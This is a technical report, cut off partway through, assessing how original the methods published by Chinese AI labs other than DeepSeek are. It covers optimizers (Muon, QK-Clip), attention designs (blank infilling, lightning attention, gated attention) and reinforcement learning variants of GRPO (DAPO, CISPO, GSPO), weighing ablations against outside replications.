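# Evidence of original research at Chinese AI labs other than DeepSeek

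## What counts as original research, and which labs are being judged

DeepSeek is the Chinese AI developer best known abroad, but five others have published methods they present as new: Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and ByteDance Seed. Some change the internal design of a large language model, and others change how a lab trains it.

Observers disagree about what lies behind the labs' progress. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits Chinese labs with architectural and training advances that have become industry standards. Luong's main examples, however, are techniques that DeepSeek popularized but did not invent. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the progress depends "in significant part on capabilities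 extracted from American models". Both views can be right about the same lab, since a team can invent a training method and also train its model on a rival's answers.

### The five labs

Qwen is the main AI lab in Alibaba's cloud division. It releases open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) in many sizes. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of these models by March 2026. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

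Moonshot, a start-up with Alibaba as a lead investor, makes the Kimi models. It offered its early models only as a paid service and switched to open weights in 2025, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which ranked 19 Chinese labs that summer by their open releases. MiniMax, a start-up that has since listed in Hong Kong, made the same switch with its language models but kept its image and video generators closed.

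Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 it kept its flagship GLM-4 closed but released the weights of a much smaller version. Its flagship language models have had open weights since GLM-4.5 in July 2025.

ByteDance Seed is the research arm of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Interconnects likened it to Meta's research division because it publishes many papers and a varied set of research models. Outsiders can try Seed's published methods on other models, but they cannot confirm what those methods contribute to ByteDance's own products, because its main commercial models are mostly closed. Even labs that release their models' weights usually keep their training data private.

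### Terms

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text one token (a piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. Post-training then teaches it to answer, reason and use tools. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it toward those that earn a higher reward. In both phases, a rule called an optimizer turns measured errors into changes to the model's parameters. AdamW has long been the default optimizer.

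Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others to determine how much weight to give them. The model computes a raw score for each pair of tokens, called the attention logit, then converts each token's scores into weights that add up to one. A text of *n* tokens has about *n*² pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the computation. Linear attention avoids comparing every pair, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

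A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) describes a model that has 355 billion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token.

An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one component to measure what it contributes. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. In the original technical sense, the student learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model do not expose these probabilities, as Interconnects points out, so a lab that distils a rival's model collects its written answers instead. Labs also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which Anthropic accepts as legitimate.

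### Checks for originality

Four questions, taken in order, test whether a method is original research that holds up.

| Question | What a yes shows | What a no shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper separate what is new from what it takes from others? | The lab has a definite idea to its credit. | The work may be skilled engineering without a new method. |
| Does an ablation isolate the new part? | The new part produced the gain, at the size and on the tasks tested. | The gain may come from more data, a larger model or a borrowed component. |
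| Have outsiders reproduced or adopted the method? | It works for people who did not invent it. | Very little if the method is recent. If it is old and public, others probably found it not worth the cost. |
| Did the lab itself keep it? | The lab's later experience justified using it again. | The lab came to prefer something else, though the original result may still stand. |

Whether a model learned its abilities from a rival's outputs is a separate question from whether the lab did original research, and it affects some evidence more than others. A sound ablation trains versions of a model with and without the new component on the same data, so copied answers would help both versions and the difference between them would still measure the component. A benchmark score has no such control, so if the model learned from a rival's answers, its score partly reflects the rival's work. The two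 questions can't be separated when the lab's claimed invention is a method for making training data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to borrow from another lab's model. According to Interconnects, the model being trained must generate its own attempts, which use most of the computing power, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. A rival's model could still write the exercises or grade the answers.

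Published reports seldom make clear where the data came from. The GLM-4.5 Team, for instance, write that they used "existing LLMs", without specifying whose, to generate examples of tool use.

### An early case: GLM blank infilling

The GLM line began as a university project. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new pre-training objective, the task a model is trained on. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to slides from Tsinghua University, the paper appeared at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in 2022, and the follow-up on GLM-130B appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

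At the time, there were three main families of language models. OpenAI's GPT predicted each token from the ones before it, which suited writing but meant the model couldn't use the text that came after. Google's BERT predicted hidden words from the text on both sides, which suited comprehension but not writing. Google's T5 did both, with one network for processing the input and another for generating the output. Du and colleagues wanted a single network for all of these tasks.

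Their objective, autoregressive blank infilling, works as follows. Take the sentence "The river froze in early January" and remove two spans, "froze" and "early January". The model sees "The river ___ in ___" and can look in both directions across the visible words. It then fills the blanks one at a time, in random order, writing each from left to right. If it fills "early January" first, it can use those words when it comes to "froze". Formally, training maximises

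$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\left(s_{z_i}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\, s_{z_{<i}}\right)\right]$$

where *x*-corrupt is the text with its *m* blanks, *z* is a random order of the blanks, and each span *s* depends on the visible text and on the spans already filled.

Du and colleagues acknowledged that T5 already used blank filling. They presented two additions as their own. The first was predicting the spans in random order, for which they cited a similar idea in XLNet, a 2019 model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. The second was a two-part position code that gives each token in a blank the position of that blank in the text and the token's own place within the span, so the model has no advance information about the length of the missing passage. The paper made a real but narrow original contribution by combining known ideas in a new way and adding a new way of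 marking positions.

The experiments support the method less strongly than the headline result suggests. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GLM averaged 77.0, while a BERT model of the same size and with the same training data averaged 72.0. But GLM also used a borrowed technique that rewrites each task as a fill-in-the-blank question. BERT reached 73.2 with that technique, which reduces GLM's lead to 3.8 points. Without it, GLM scored 70.0, two points below BERT.

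The ablation of the random order also needs careful interpretation. Without shuffling, GLM's average fell from 77.0 to 68.5. Nearly all of the loss came from four of the eight tasks, and accuracy on two of those, both yes-or-no tasks, dropped close to chance. This could mean that training failed on particular tasks rather than that the model understood language less well in general. A variant with a distinct marker for each blank, as in T5, scored 76.0. Du and colleagues describe T5 as roughly GLM with such markers and without shuffling. If the variant also lacked shuffling, which is unclear from the paper, GLM's advantage over a T5-like design was one point.

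When the team also trained GLM to write long passages, it predicted ordinary text less well than a GPT model of equal size. It needed about a quarter more parameters to come close.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a joint project of Tsinghua and Zhipu, then applied the blank-infilling objective to a model with 130 billion parameters. Blank infilling covered 95 percent of the training tokens, and prepared instruction datasets covered the rest. In 70 percent of the blank-infilling sequences, the blank ran to the end of the text, so the model read an opening and wrote the continuation, which is much closer to GPT's task than filling the short gaps of 2021.

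The team compared GLM-130B with OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, the open collaboration BLOOM-176B and Google's PaLM. GLM-130B scored 80.2 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, ahead of GPT-3 and the much larger PaLM. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, it led GPT-3 by only 0.9 percent. When the team restricted the model to using only the preceding words, as GPT does, its LAMBADA result was comparable to those of GPT-3 and OPT. This is the closest thing to an ablation at that scale, and it suggests that the gain on LAMBADA came from using context in both directions.

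Much of the remaining work was engineering, and the team stated what it had borrowed. After more than 30 failed trials, they settled on DeepNorm, which keeps very deep networks stable, and rotary position encoding, both from earlier work. They took a fix for sudden jumps in training error from CogView, the same group's image generator. They also found that attention logits grew too large for the number format in use, a problem that Moonshot's MuonClip later tackled differently. They released the weights, code and training logs, including a record of what had failed.

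According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), GLM-130B matched GPT-3 on various measures in HELM, Stanford University's comparison of language models, in November 2022. This result didn't show how much GLM-130B's training objective, blank infilling, had contributed, because HELM tested finished models and there was no GPT-style model of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with. GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and PaLM all used GPT's objective, which remained the usual choice elsewhere.

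Zhipu itself moved away from blank infilling. GLM-4 still had a two-dimensional position code in 2024, but combined it with components that had become standard across the industry. The systems-analysis.ru reference page *GLM (Zhipu AI)* classes GLM-4 and GLM-5 as ordinary left-to-right models. In their account of pre-training, the GLM-4.5 Team mention only a related technique, fill-in-the-middle, and only for source code. Blank infilling had done best on comprehension tests and was weaker at text prediction in 2021. This may be one reason Zhipu moved away from it, since fluent writing mattered more once chatbots became the main product.

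The GLM-130B team trained the model on public text collections and Chinese web pages between May and July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT months later, so copying from a chatbot cannot explain GLM-130B's results.

### Why "indigenous" is ambiguous

A Chinese lab can be the first to publish a method that draws on people and ideas from other countries. Yujie Qian, one of the GLM paper's two lead authors, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zhilin Yang, a corresponding author who later founded Moonshot, had been first author on XLNet. Although the ideas and some of the people had moved between countries, it is reasonable to count GLM as Chinese research because most of the team and the funding were in China.

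Hardware makes the label even less clear. GLM-130B was trained on 96 servers containing 768 Nvidia A100 chips, which are American-designed. But more recently, the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The choice of chip is some evidence of a country's self-reliance, but almost none of who thought of a training method.

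Chinese labs also build on one another's work. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu used the Muon optimizer, an American design that Moonshot had adapted for large models, and DeepSeek's method for balancing work among experts. GLM-5 later used DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to systems-analysis.ru. Such borrowing counts in favour of the lab that supplied the method, because a competitor found it worth using. It also means that a strong Zhipu model is partly evidence of research at DeepSeek and Moonshot. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models too.

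## New optimizer and attention designs from Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba

### Muon and Moonlight

Keller Jordan and other researchers created Muon, the optimizer that Zhipu used for GLM-4.5, and published it in 2024. Moonshot adapted it twice, first for a small model called Moonlight and then for Kimi K2. Moonshot's claim to originality therefore rests on what it added to Muon.

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. At each training step, Muon combines a matrix's latest corrections with those from recent steps in a running total called momentum. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. A few directions usually dominate the momentum, and an ordinary update would mostly follow those. Muon instead orthogonalizes the momentum, which means it sets all the singular values to about one, so the update moves the weights about equally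 far in every direction. If the momentum is *UΣVᵀ*, where *Σ* holds the singular values, the update is approximately *UVᵀ*.

Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales the momentum down to a starting matrix *X*₀ and repeats this step five times:

$$X_{k+1}=aX_k+b\,(X_kX_k^{\top})X_k+c\,(X_kX_k^{\top})^2X_k$$

with *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. The effect on each singular value *x* is to replace it with *ax* + *bx*³ + *cx*⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1.

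When Moonshot tried Muon on larger models and more text, its advantage over AdamW shrank because the weights kept growing. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, made two changes, the first of which was to add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as AdamW already did. In a test with 800 million parameters, plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower error than plain Muon or AdamW.

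The second change matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. For a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, Muon's typical change to a weight is 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so the weights in large matrices move less. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*), which makes the typical change 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. In a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, it would otherwise be 1/64. AdamW's changes usually lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so a lab can switch to Muon and keep the settings it tuned for AdamW. Liu and colleagues acknowledged concurrent work by others on both problems. Their contribution was to make an American optimizer work at scale, and they released the code for running it across many chips.

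Using models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Moonshot researchers estimated that the Muon optimizer needs about 52 percent of AdamW's computation to reach the same error. They also trained two versions of Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with the same settings except for the optimizer. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 19.8 against 16.1 on the mathematics test MATH. The two were nearly level on MMLU, and the AdamW version scored two points higher on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Both versions were trained on the same data, so copied answers in that data cannot explain the difference.

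### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

Scaling up Muon training further exposed another problem. Some attention logits grew without limit, which can make training unstable. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. In each head, every token has a query, which represents the information to look for in other tokens, and a key, which represents the information the token can provide. The attention logit for two tokens is the product of one's query and the other's key. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) hypothesized that Muon's updates push in all directions at once, so they are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights, and that multiplying queries by keys compounds the growth.

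Neither of the two existing remedies suited Kimi K2. Capping the logits directly still lets the underlying queries and keys grow. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size, which requires the complete keys. Kimi K2 does not fully reconstruct them when it runs, because it uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek.

Moonshot's answer, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each optimizer step, it looks up the largest logit that each head *h* produced and computes

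$$\gamma_h=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{S^{h}_{\max}}\right)$$

where *S*-max is that logit and *τ* is a chosen limit. Suppose the largest logit is 400 and the limit is 100. Then *γ* is 0.25, and QK-Clip multiplies the query weights and the key weights by its square root, 0.5. Both factors of the product are now half as large, so the same pair of tokens gives a logit of 100. Heads below the limit have a *γ* of 1 and stay unchanged. DeepSeek's design also has a part of the key that all heads share. QK-Clip leaves this part alone and applies the whole reduction to the matching part of the query. Moonshot calls the combination of its adapted Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip.

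There is good evidence that the problem exists. In a trial run with 9 billion active parameters and plain Muon, the largest logits soon exceeded 1,000. There is also good evidence, at small scale, that QK-Clip is harmless. The team trained two models with 0.5 billion active parameters, one without QK-Clip and one with it set to a strict limit of 30. Their error curves were nearly identical, and scores on other tasks showed no statistically significant drop.

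The evidence that QK-Clip prevents failures in a large model is weaker. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in training error). QK-Clip acted on 12.7 percent of the attention heads at some point in the first 70,000 steps and on none after that. But Moonshot did not train a second full-size model without QK-Clip, so nobody knows whether such a run would have failed.

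Kimi K2 uses a modified version of DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Both models have 61 layers and send each token to eight experts, plus one that all tokens share. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and cut the attention heads from 128 to 64, based on its experiments. With the number of active experts fixed, adding experts lowered the error for the same computation. Doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but would have raised the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 percent. These changes were careful tuning of another lab's design, and most of what is original in Kimi K2's pre-training is the optimizer.

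### How Muon and QK-Clip fared outside Moonshot

The most careful outside comparison did not reproduce the twofold gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives at Stanford University. They tuned each optimizer separately, because a badly tuned AdamW makes its rivals look better than they are. In one widely used baseline, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

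Wen and colleagues found that the best alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in models of 0.1 billion parameters, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the Muon model had no advantage on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. They predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

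Moonshot had also tuned its AdamW baseline, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for its higher figure. Wen and colleagues pointed out that Moonshot's estimate covered only one ratio of training text to model size, and that Moonshot compared the two Moonlight versions partway through training, when the ranking of optimizers can still change. The gain may also shrink with scale, since error falls very slightly faster with added computation under AdamW than under Muon in Moonshot's own fitted curves. However, the Stanford tests stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the number Kimi K2 activates for each token, and included no mixture-of-experts models. Muon probably saves computation, but "twice as efficient" is best read as a result for small models under one set of conditions.

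Other developers have nevertheless chosen Muon for very large models. Most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use it, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). The paper also describes preliminary runs of another model, Laguna M.1, that used Muon without Moonlight's matched update size. The model's experts stopped working properly after about 450 billion tokens, and training eventually broke down. This supports Moonshot's adjustment, although the runs may also have used the wrong weight-decay setting.

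Training with Muon can run smoothly without QK-Clip. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee, an American start-up, used Muon to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. Arcee cited Moonshot's finding that logits grow faster under Muon, but controlled them with QK-Norm, as Zhipu had done in GLM-4.5. It also used an earlier rule from Jordan's group instead of Moonshot's matched update size. Its run had no loss spikes either.

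QK-Clip has spread less widely than Muon, but at least one other developer has found it useful. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers applied QK-Clip "following MuonClip" and adapted it to a different kind of attention, in which several queries share a key.

Nvidia has added Muon to Megatron Core, its software library for training large models, and names Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as models trained with Muon. In a test with Kimi K2's architecture on 256 chips, switching from AdamW to Muon slowed the model's own computation by only about 2 percent. The addition shows demand for Muon among Nvidia's customers, but Nvidia used AdamW for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hernanz.

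Moonshot AI kept using Muon. *Kimi K3* (2026), its July announcement of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, describes "Per-Head Muon", which optimizes each attention head independently. The announcement does not mention QK-Clip, so it is unclear whether the lab still needed it.

### Lightning attention at MiniMax

MiniMax changed attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Besides a query and a key, each token has a value, the information it passes on. For a text of *n* tokens, the queries, keys and values form three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, each with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width of a head. Standard attention multiplies *Q* by *Kᵀ* to get all *n*² logits, converts them into weights with the softmax function, and multiplies the result by *V*. Because softmax comes between the two multiplications, their order is fixed.

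Linear attention removes softmax. The order then no longer matters:

$$(QK^{\top})V = Q(K^{\top}V)$$

Computing the left side produces an *n* by *n* table and takes about *n*²*d* multiplications per product, while the right side produces a *d* by *d* table and takes about *nd*². For a million tokens and a head width of 128, that is 128 trillion multiplications versus 16 billion, or about 7,800 times as many.

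Generating text complicates this, because each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The left side can enforce this rule by erasing the entries for later tokens from the large table. The right side never builds that table, and its small one combines information from all the tokens. One solution is to go through the text token by token and keep a running total of *KᵀV*, so that each query uses only the current and earlier tokens. This takes little computation in theory but is slow on graphics chips, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

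Lightning attention solves the problem by tiling, or cutting the text into blocks. Within a block, it uses the left side and erases the forbidden entries, which takes little computation because the table is small. For everything before the block, it uses the right side, with nothing to erase because those tokens are all earlier. It adds the two results, updates the running total and moves to the next block. With blocks of 250 tokens, a text of a million tokens takes 4,000 steps in sequence instead of a million. The work inside the blocks adds some computation, so the saving is smaller than 7,800-fold, but total computation still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

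MiniMax did not invent linear attention, which *MiniMax-01* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by de Brébisson and Vincent. It attributes the tiling method to members of MiniMax's own team, who had published it in 2024. The references in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on the lab's later reasoning model, include two other versions of linear attention, cosFormer and TransNormer, which Zhen Qin, Yiran Zhong and colleagues had published by 2022. MiniMax brought in researchers with an established research programme and gave them the means to test it at a much larger scale.

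That test was new. Lightning attention alone did about as well as standard attention on most tasks but failed at finding a specific fact in a long text, probably because it compresses everything that came before into a running total of fixed size. The team therefore used lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and standard attention in the eighth. The resulting model, MiniMax-Text-01, had 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active per token, and could handle texts of up to 4 million tokens. Because every eighth layer still does the full computation of standard attention, the combined design reduces the total computation for attention only about eightfold on very long texts.

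MiniMax's ablations supported the combined design. The company trained two 28-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with standard attention throughout and one with the combined design. The combined model scored 32.2 on BBH, against 28.2 for the standard model. It was almost level on MMLU and slightly behind on a Chinese knowledge test and on school mathematics. In another comparison, using 3-billion-parameter models, the combined design scored 98.0 on finding facts in long texts. The best alternative, which mostly limited attention to nearby text, scored 57.9 at a similar training speed.

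Even so, MiniMax went back to standard attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained why in a post on the lab's website, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The combined design had looked as good as standard attention on the usual benchmarks, such as BBH, but at larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which the model must link several facts to reach an answer. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match standard attention on them, but could not be sure that the improvement would hold in larger models or that no other weaknesses remained.

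Linear attention's computational savings were also hard to achieve in practice. In theory, it needs less computation than standard attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens. But it required more precise arithmetic, and the software for serving it to users was immature. For example, the software lacked an efficient way to reuse work on text the model had already processed, which matters in long conversations. For its M3 model in 2026, MiniMax instead saved computation with sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others.

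Dropping lightning attention counts against its practical value but not its originality. *MiniMax-01* notes that none of the leading open models of the time, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, used linear attention, so MiniMax had no openly published model of that size to imitate. The paper's ablations remain valid for the tasks they covered, but they were too narrow to reveal the weakness. Sun's account is also a useful research result, because it gives other labs notice of a flaw that MiniMax's published scores did not show.

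Moonshot built Kimi K3 on Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention it had introduced in its earlier Kimi Linear model. According to *Kimi K3*, study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, the K3 version uses the same algorithm but limits the range of one quantity to run more efficiently on graphics chips. Like MiniMax-01, K3 combines linear attention, which needs less computation, with more conventional attention layers.

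### Gated attention at Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team made a much smaller change to attention, which has been accepted more readily. Because an attention head's weights add up to one, the head must give weight to some token even when nothing in the text is relevant. Models often give a lot of weight to a token that carries little information, such as the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

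In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues proposed adding a gate after the attention step:

$$\tilde{o}=o\odot\sigma(W_g x)$$

Here *o* is the output of attention and *x* is the layer's input for that token. The model learns the matrix *W*-g, and the sigmoid function *σ* turns each resulting number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies each entry of *o* by the corresponding value. A value of 0.02 reduces an entry to 2 percent of its original size, so the model can almost remove the output of a head that isn't useful.

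Gates already existed, including one in lightning attention. Qiu and colleagues worked out where a gate helps and why by varying its position and form in more than 30 experiments. According to Sirovatka and colleagues' summary, the gate reduced attention sinks and extreme internal values, improved benchmark scores and helped models handle longer texts.

The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The selection committee expected wide adoption because the change is easy to make and the evidence for it is extensive. It also praised the team for sharing results that required industrial-scale computing only a company could provide, at a time when many labs had become more secretive. Most of the authors worked at Alibaba, and others were at the University of Edinburgh, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua. The Stanford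 author, Kaiyue Wen, also led the optimizer comparison that found smaller gains for Muon than Moonshot had.

Arcee, an American developer, adopted Alibaba's gate for its Trinity models, partly because it seemed to make loss spikes less common. Arcee also made several other changes meant to stabilize training, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed to Trinity's smooth training run. But Arcee found Alibaba's published evidence convincing enough to build the method into its largest model. Kimi K3 also has a gated version of DeepSeek's latent attention, which Moonshot credits with making attention more selective.

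## Reinforcement learning methods from four labs, and Meta's test of three

In 2025, ByteDance Seed, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team each published a change to the same DeepSeek reinforcement learning algorithm. A group led by researchers at Meta then compared the three changes on one model, so there is evidence beyond the labs' own reports. Zhipu kept DeepSeek's algorithm and worked mainly on how to organize training.

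### The shared starting point: GRPO

DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program checks them. GRPO then scores each answer against the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *Â*ᵢ is its advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Unlike OpenAI's older algorithm, PPO, GRPO does not need a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the advantage.

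Labs usually generate a large batch of answers and update the model several times on it. After the first update, the answers come from an older version of the model. To correct for this, GRPO uses the importance ratio *r*, which is the new model's probability of a token divided by the old model's. If the probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03, the ratio is 3. For each token, training maximizes

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

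The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, to keep each batch from moving the model too far. Once the ratio for a token in a good answer rises above 1.2, the expression stops growing, so the token has no further effect on the update. The same happens when the ratio for a token in a bad answer falls below 0.8.

### DAPO from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua

In March 2025, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, reported trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 30 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and made four changes to GRPO.

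Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before training stopped increasing it, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit. Unlikely tokens that might start a new line of reasoning therefore gained little, and the model's answers to a question became nearly identical.

Dynamic sampling drops questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time. All the answers to such a question have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The system keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful questions.

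The token-level loss gives every token in the batch the same weight. GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, under GRPO the model learns less from good long reasoning and is penalized less for long stretches of gibberish.

The last change concerns overlong answers. Punishing every answer that hits the length limit also punishes sound reasoning, so the team first ignored such answers in training. It then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

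| Version (each row keeps the changes above it) | AIME 2024 score, percent |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling (complete DAPO) | 50 |

The 20-point gain is good evidence for the package as a whole but weaker evidence for its individual parts, because the team added them in only one order and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Dynamic sampling and the handling of long answers account for 17 of the 20 points, and Clip-Higher for only two. Any test questions that leaked into Qwen's pre-training data could also have inflated the scores, possibly by different amounts.

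DAPO's three-point lead over DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because three points is about one AIME problem and DAPO's team used its own training questions. DAPO also needed half as many training steps, but it saved less than half the computation because dynamic sampling generates extra answers at each step. The team released its code and 17,000 training problems, which let others check and reuse the work. MiniMax used those problems three months later to test a rival method.

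### CISPO from MiniMax

In early experiments for its M1 reasoning model, MiniMax found that GRPO failed to encourage long chains of reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* attributes this mainly to the clip. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark points where the model changes course, but the base model gave them low probabilities, so their ratios quickly passed the limit. Because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, the clip then excluded these words from the later rounds. DAPO's higher limit was not enough to solve the problem.

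MiniMax's answer, CISPO, caps the token's weight without discarding the token:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},c)\big)\,\hat{A}_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here *o*ᵢ,ₜ is token *t* of answer *i* to question *q*, |*o*ᵢ| is the answer's length, *π* is the model's probability, and *c* is the cap. The stop-gradient operator, "sg", makes the training software treat the capped ratio as a fixed number.

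Suppose "Wait" appears in a correct answer and its ratio has reached 3. With DAPO's upper clip of 1.28, this token's expression is min(3*Â*, 1.28*Â*) = 1.28*Â*. Small changes to the model don't alter this value, so the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is zero. Under CISPO with a cap of, say, 2, the gradient is 2*Â* times the gradient of log *π*. The token has less influence than its ratio of 3 would give it, but the model still learns from it. MiniMax acknowledges that the cap makes the gradient slightly biased.

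CISPO takes its advantage formula from GRPO, and its token-level loss, dynamic sampling and length penalty from work including DAPO. The new part is small and well defined, so it is easy to test. In MiniMax's own comparison, again on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half the training steps.

M1's full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours, at a reported rental cost of $534,700 (roughly $2 per chip-hour). That cost excludes the base model and the earlier 7.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training. It also does not reflect CISPO's contribution alone, because lightning attention reduced the compute needed to generate long answers.

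MiniMax also found and fixed a numerical mismatch in M1's training. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train the model with another. The two should assign the same probability to the same token, but for M1 the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.9, and the reward did not rise. The team traced most of the error to the model's output layer and switched that layer to more precise 32-bit numbers (FP32). The correlation rose to about 0.99, and training worked.

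### GSPO from Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team changed the ratio itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that the reward applies to a whole answer, so the correction for old data should too. In their view, the ratio of a single token rests on one sample and mostly adds noise, which builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

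$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The fraction compares the new and old models' probabilities of the complete answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*. Taking the root makes *s*ᵢ the geometric mean of the token ratios, so answers of different lengths can share one limit. If one token in a 10,000-token answer has a ratio of 3 and the others have a ratio of 1, *s*ᵢ is about 1.00011. The Qwen team's upper limit was 1.0004, so the answer stays in training, and all its tokens get equal weight. If a good answer's *s*ᵢ exceeds the limit, GSPO drops the whole answer from training.

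This matters most for mixture-of-experts models. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10 percent of the experts that handled a given answer changed after each update. A token's probability could jump just because different experts processed it. Such jumps make token ratios erratic but have much less effect on the average over a whole answer. With GSPO, the Qwen team no longer needed to record which experts each answer used and force the updated model to use them again, which had taken extra memory and communication between chips.

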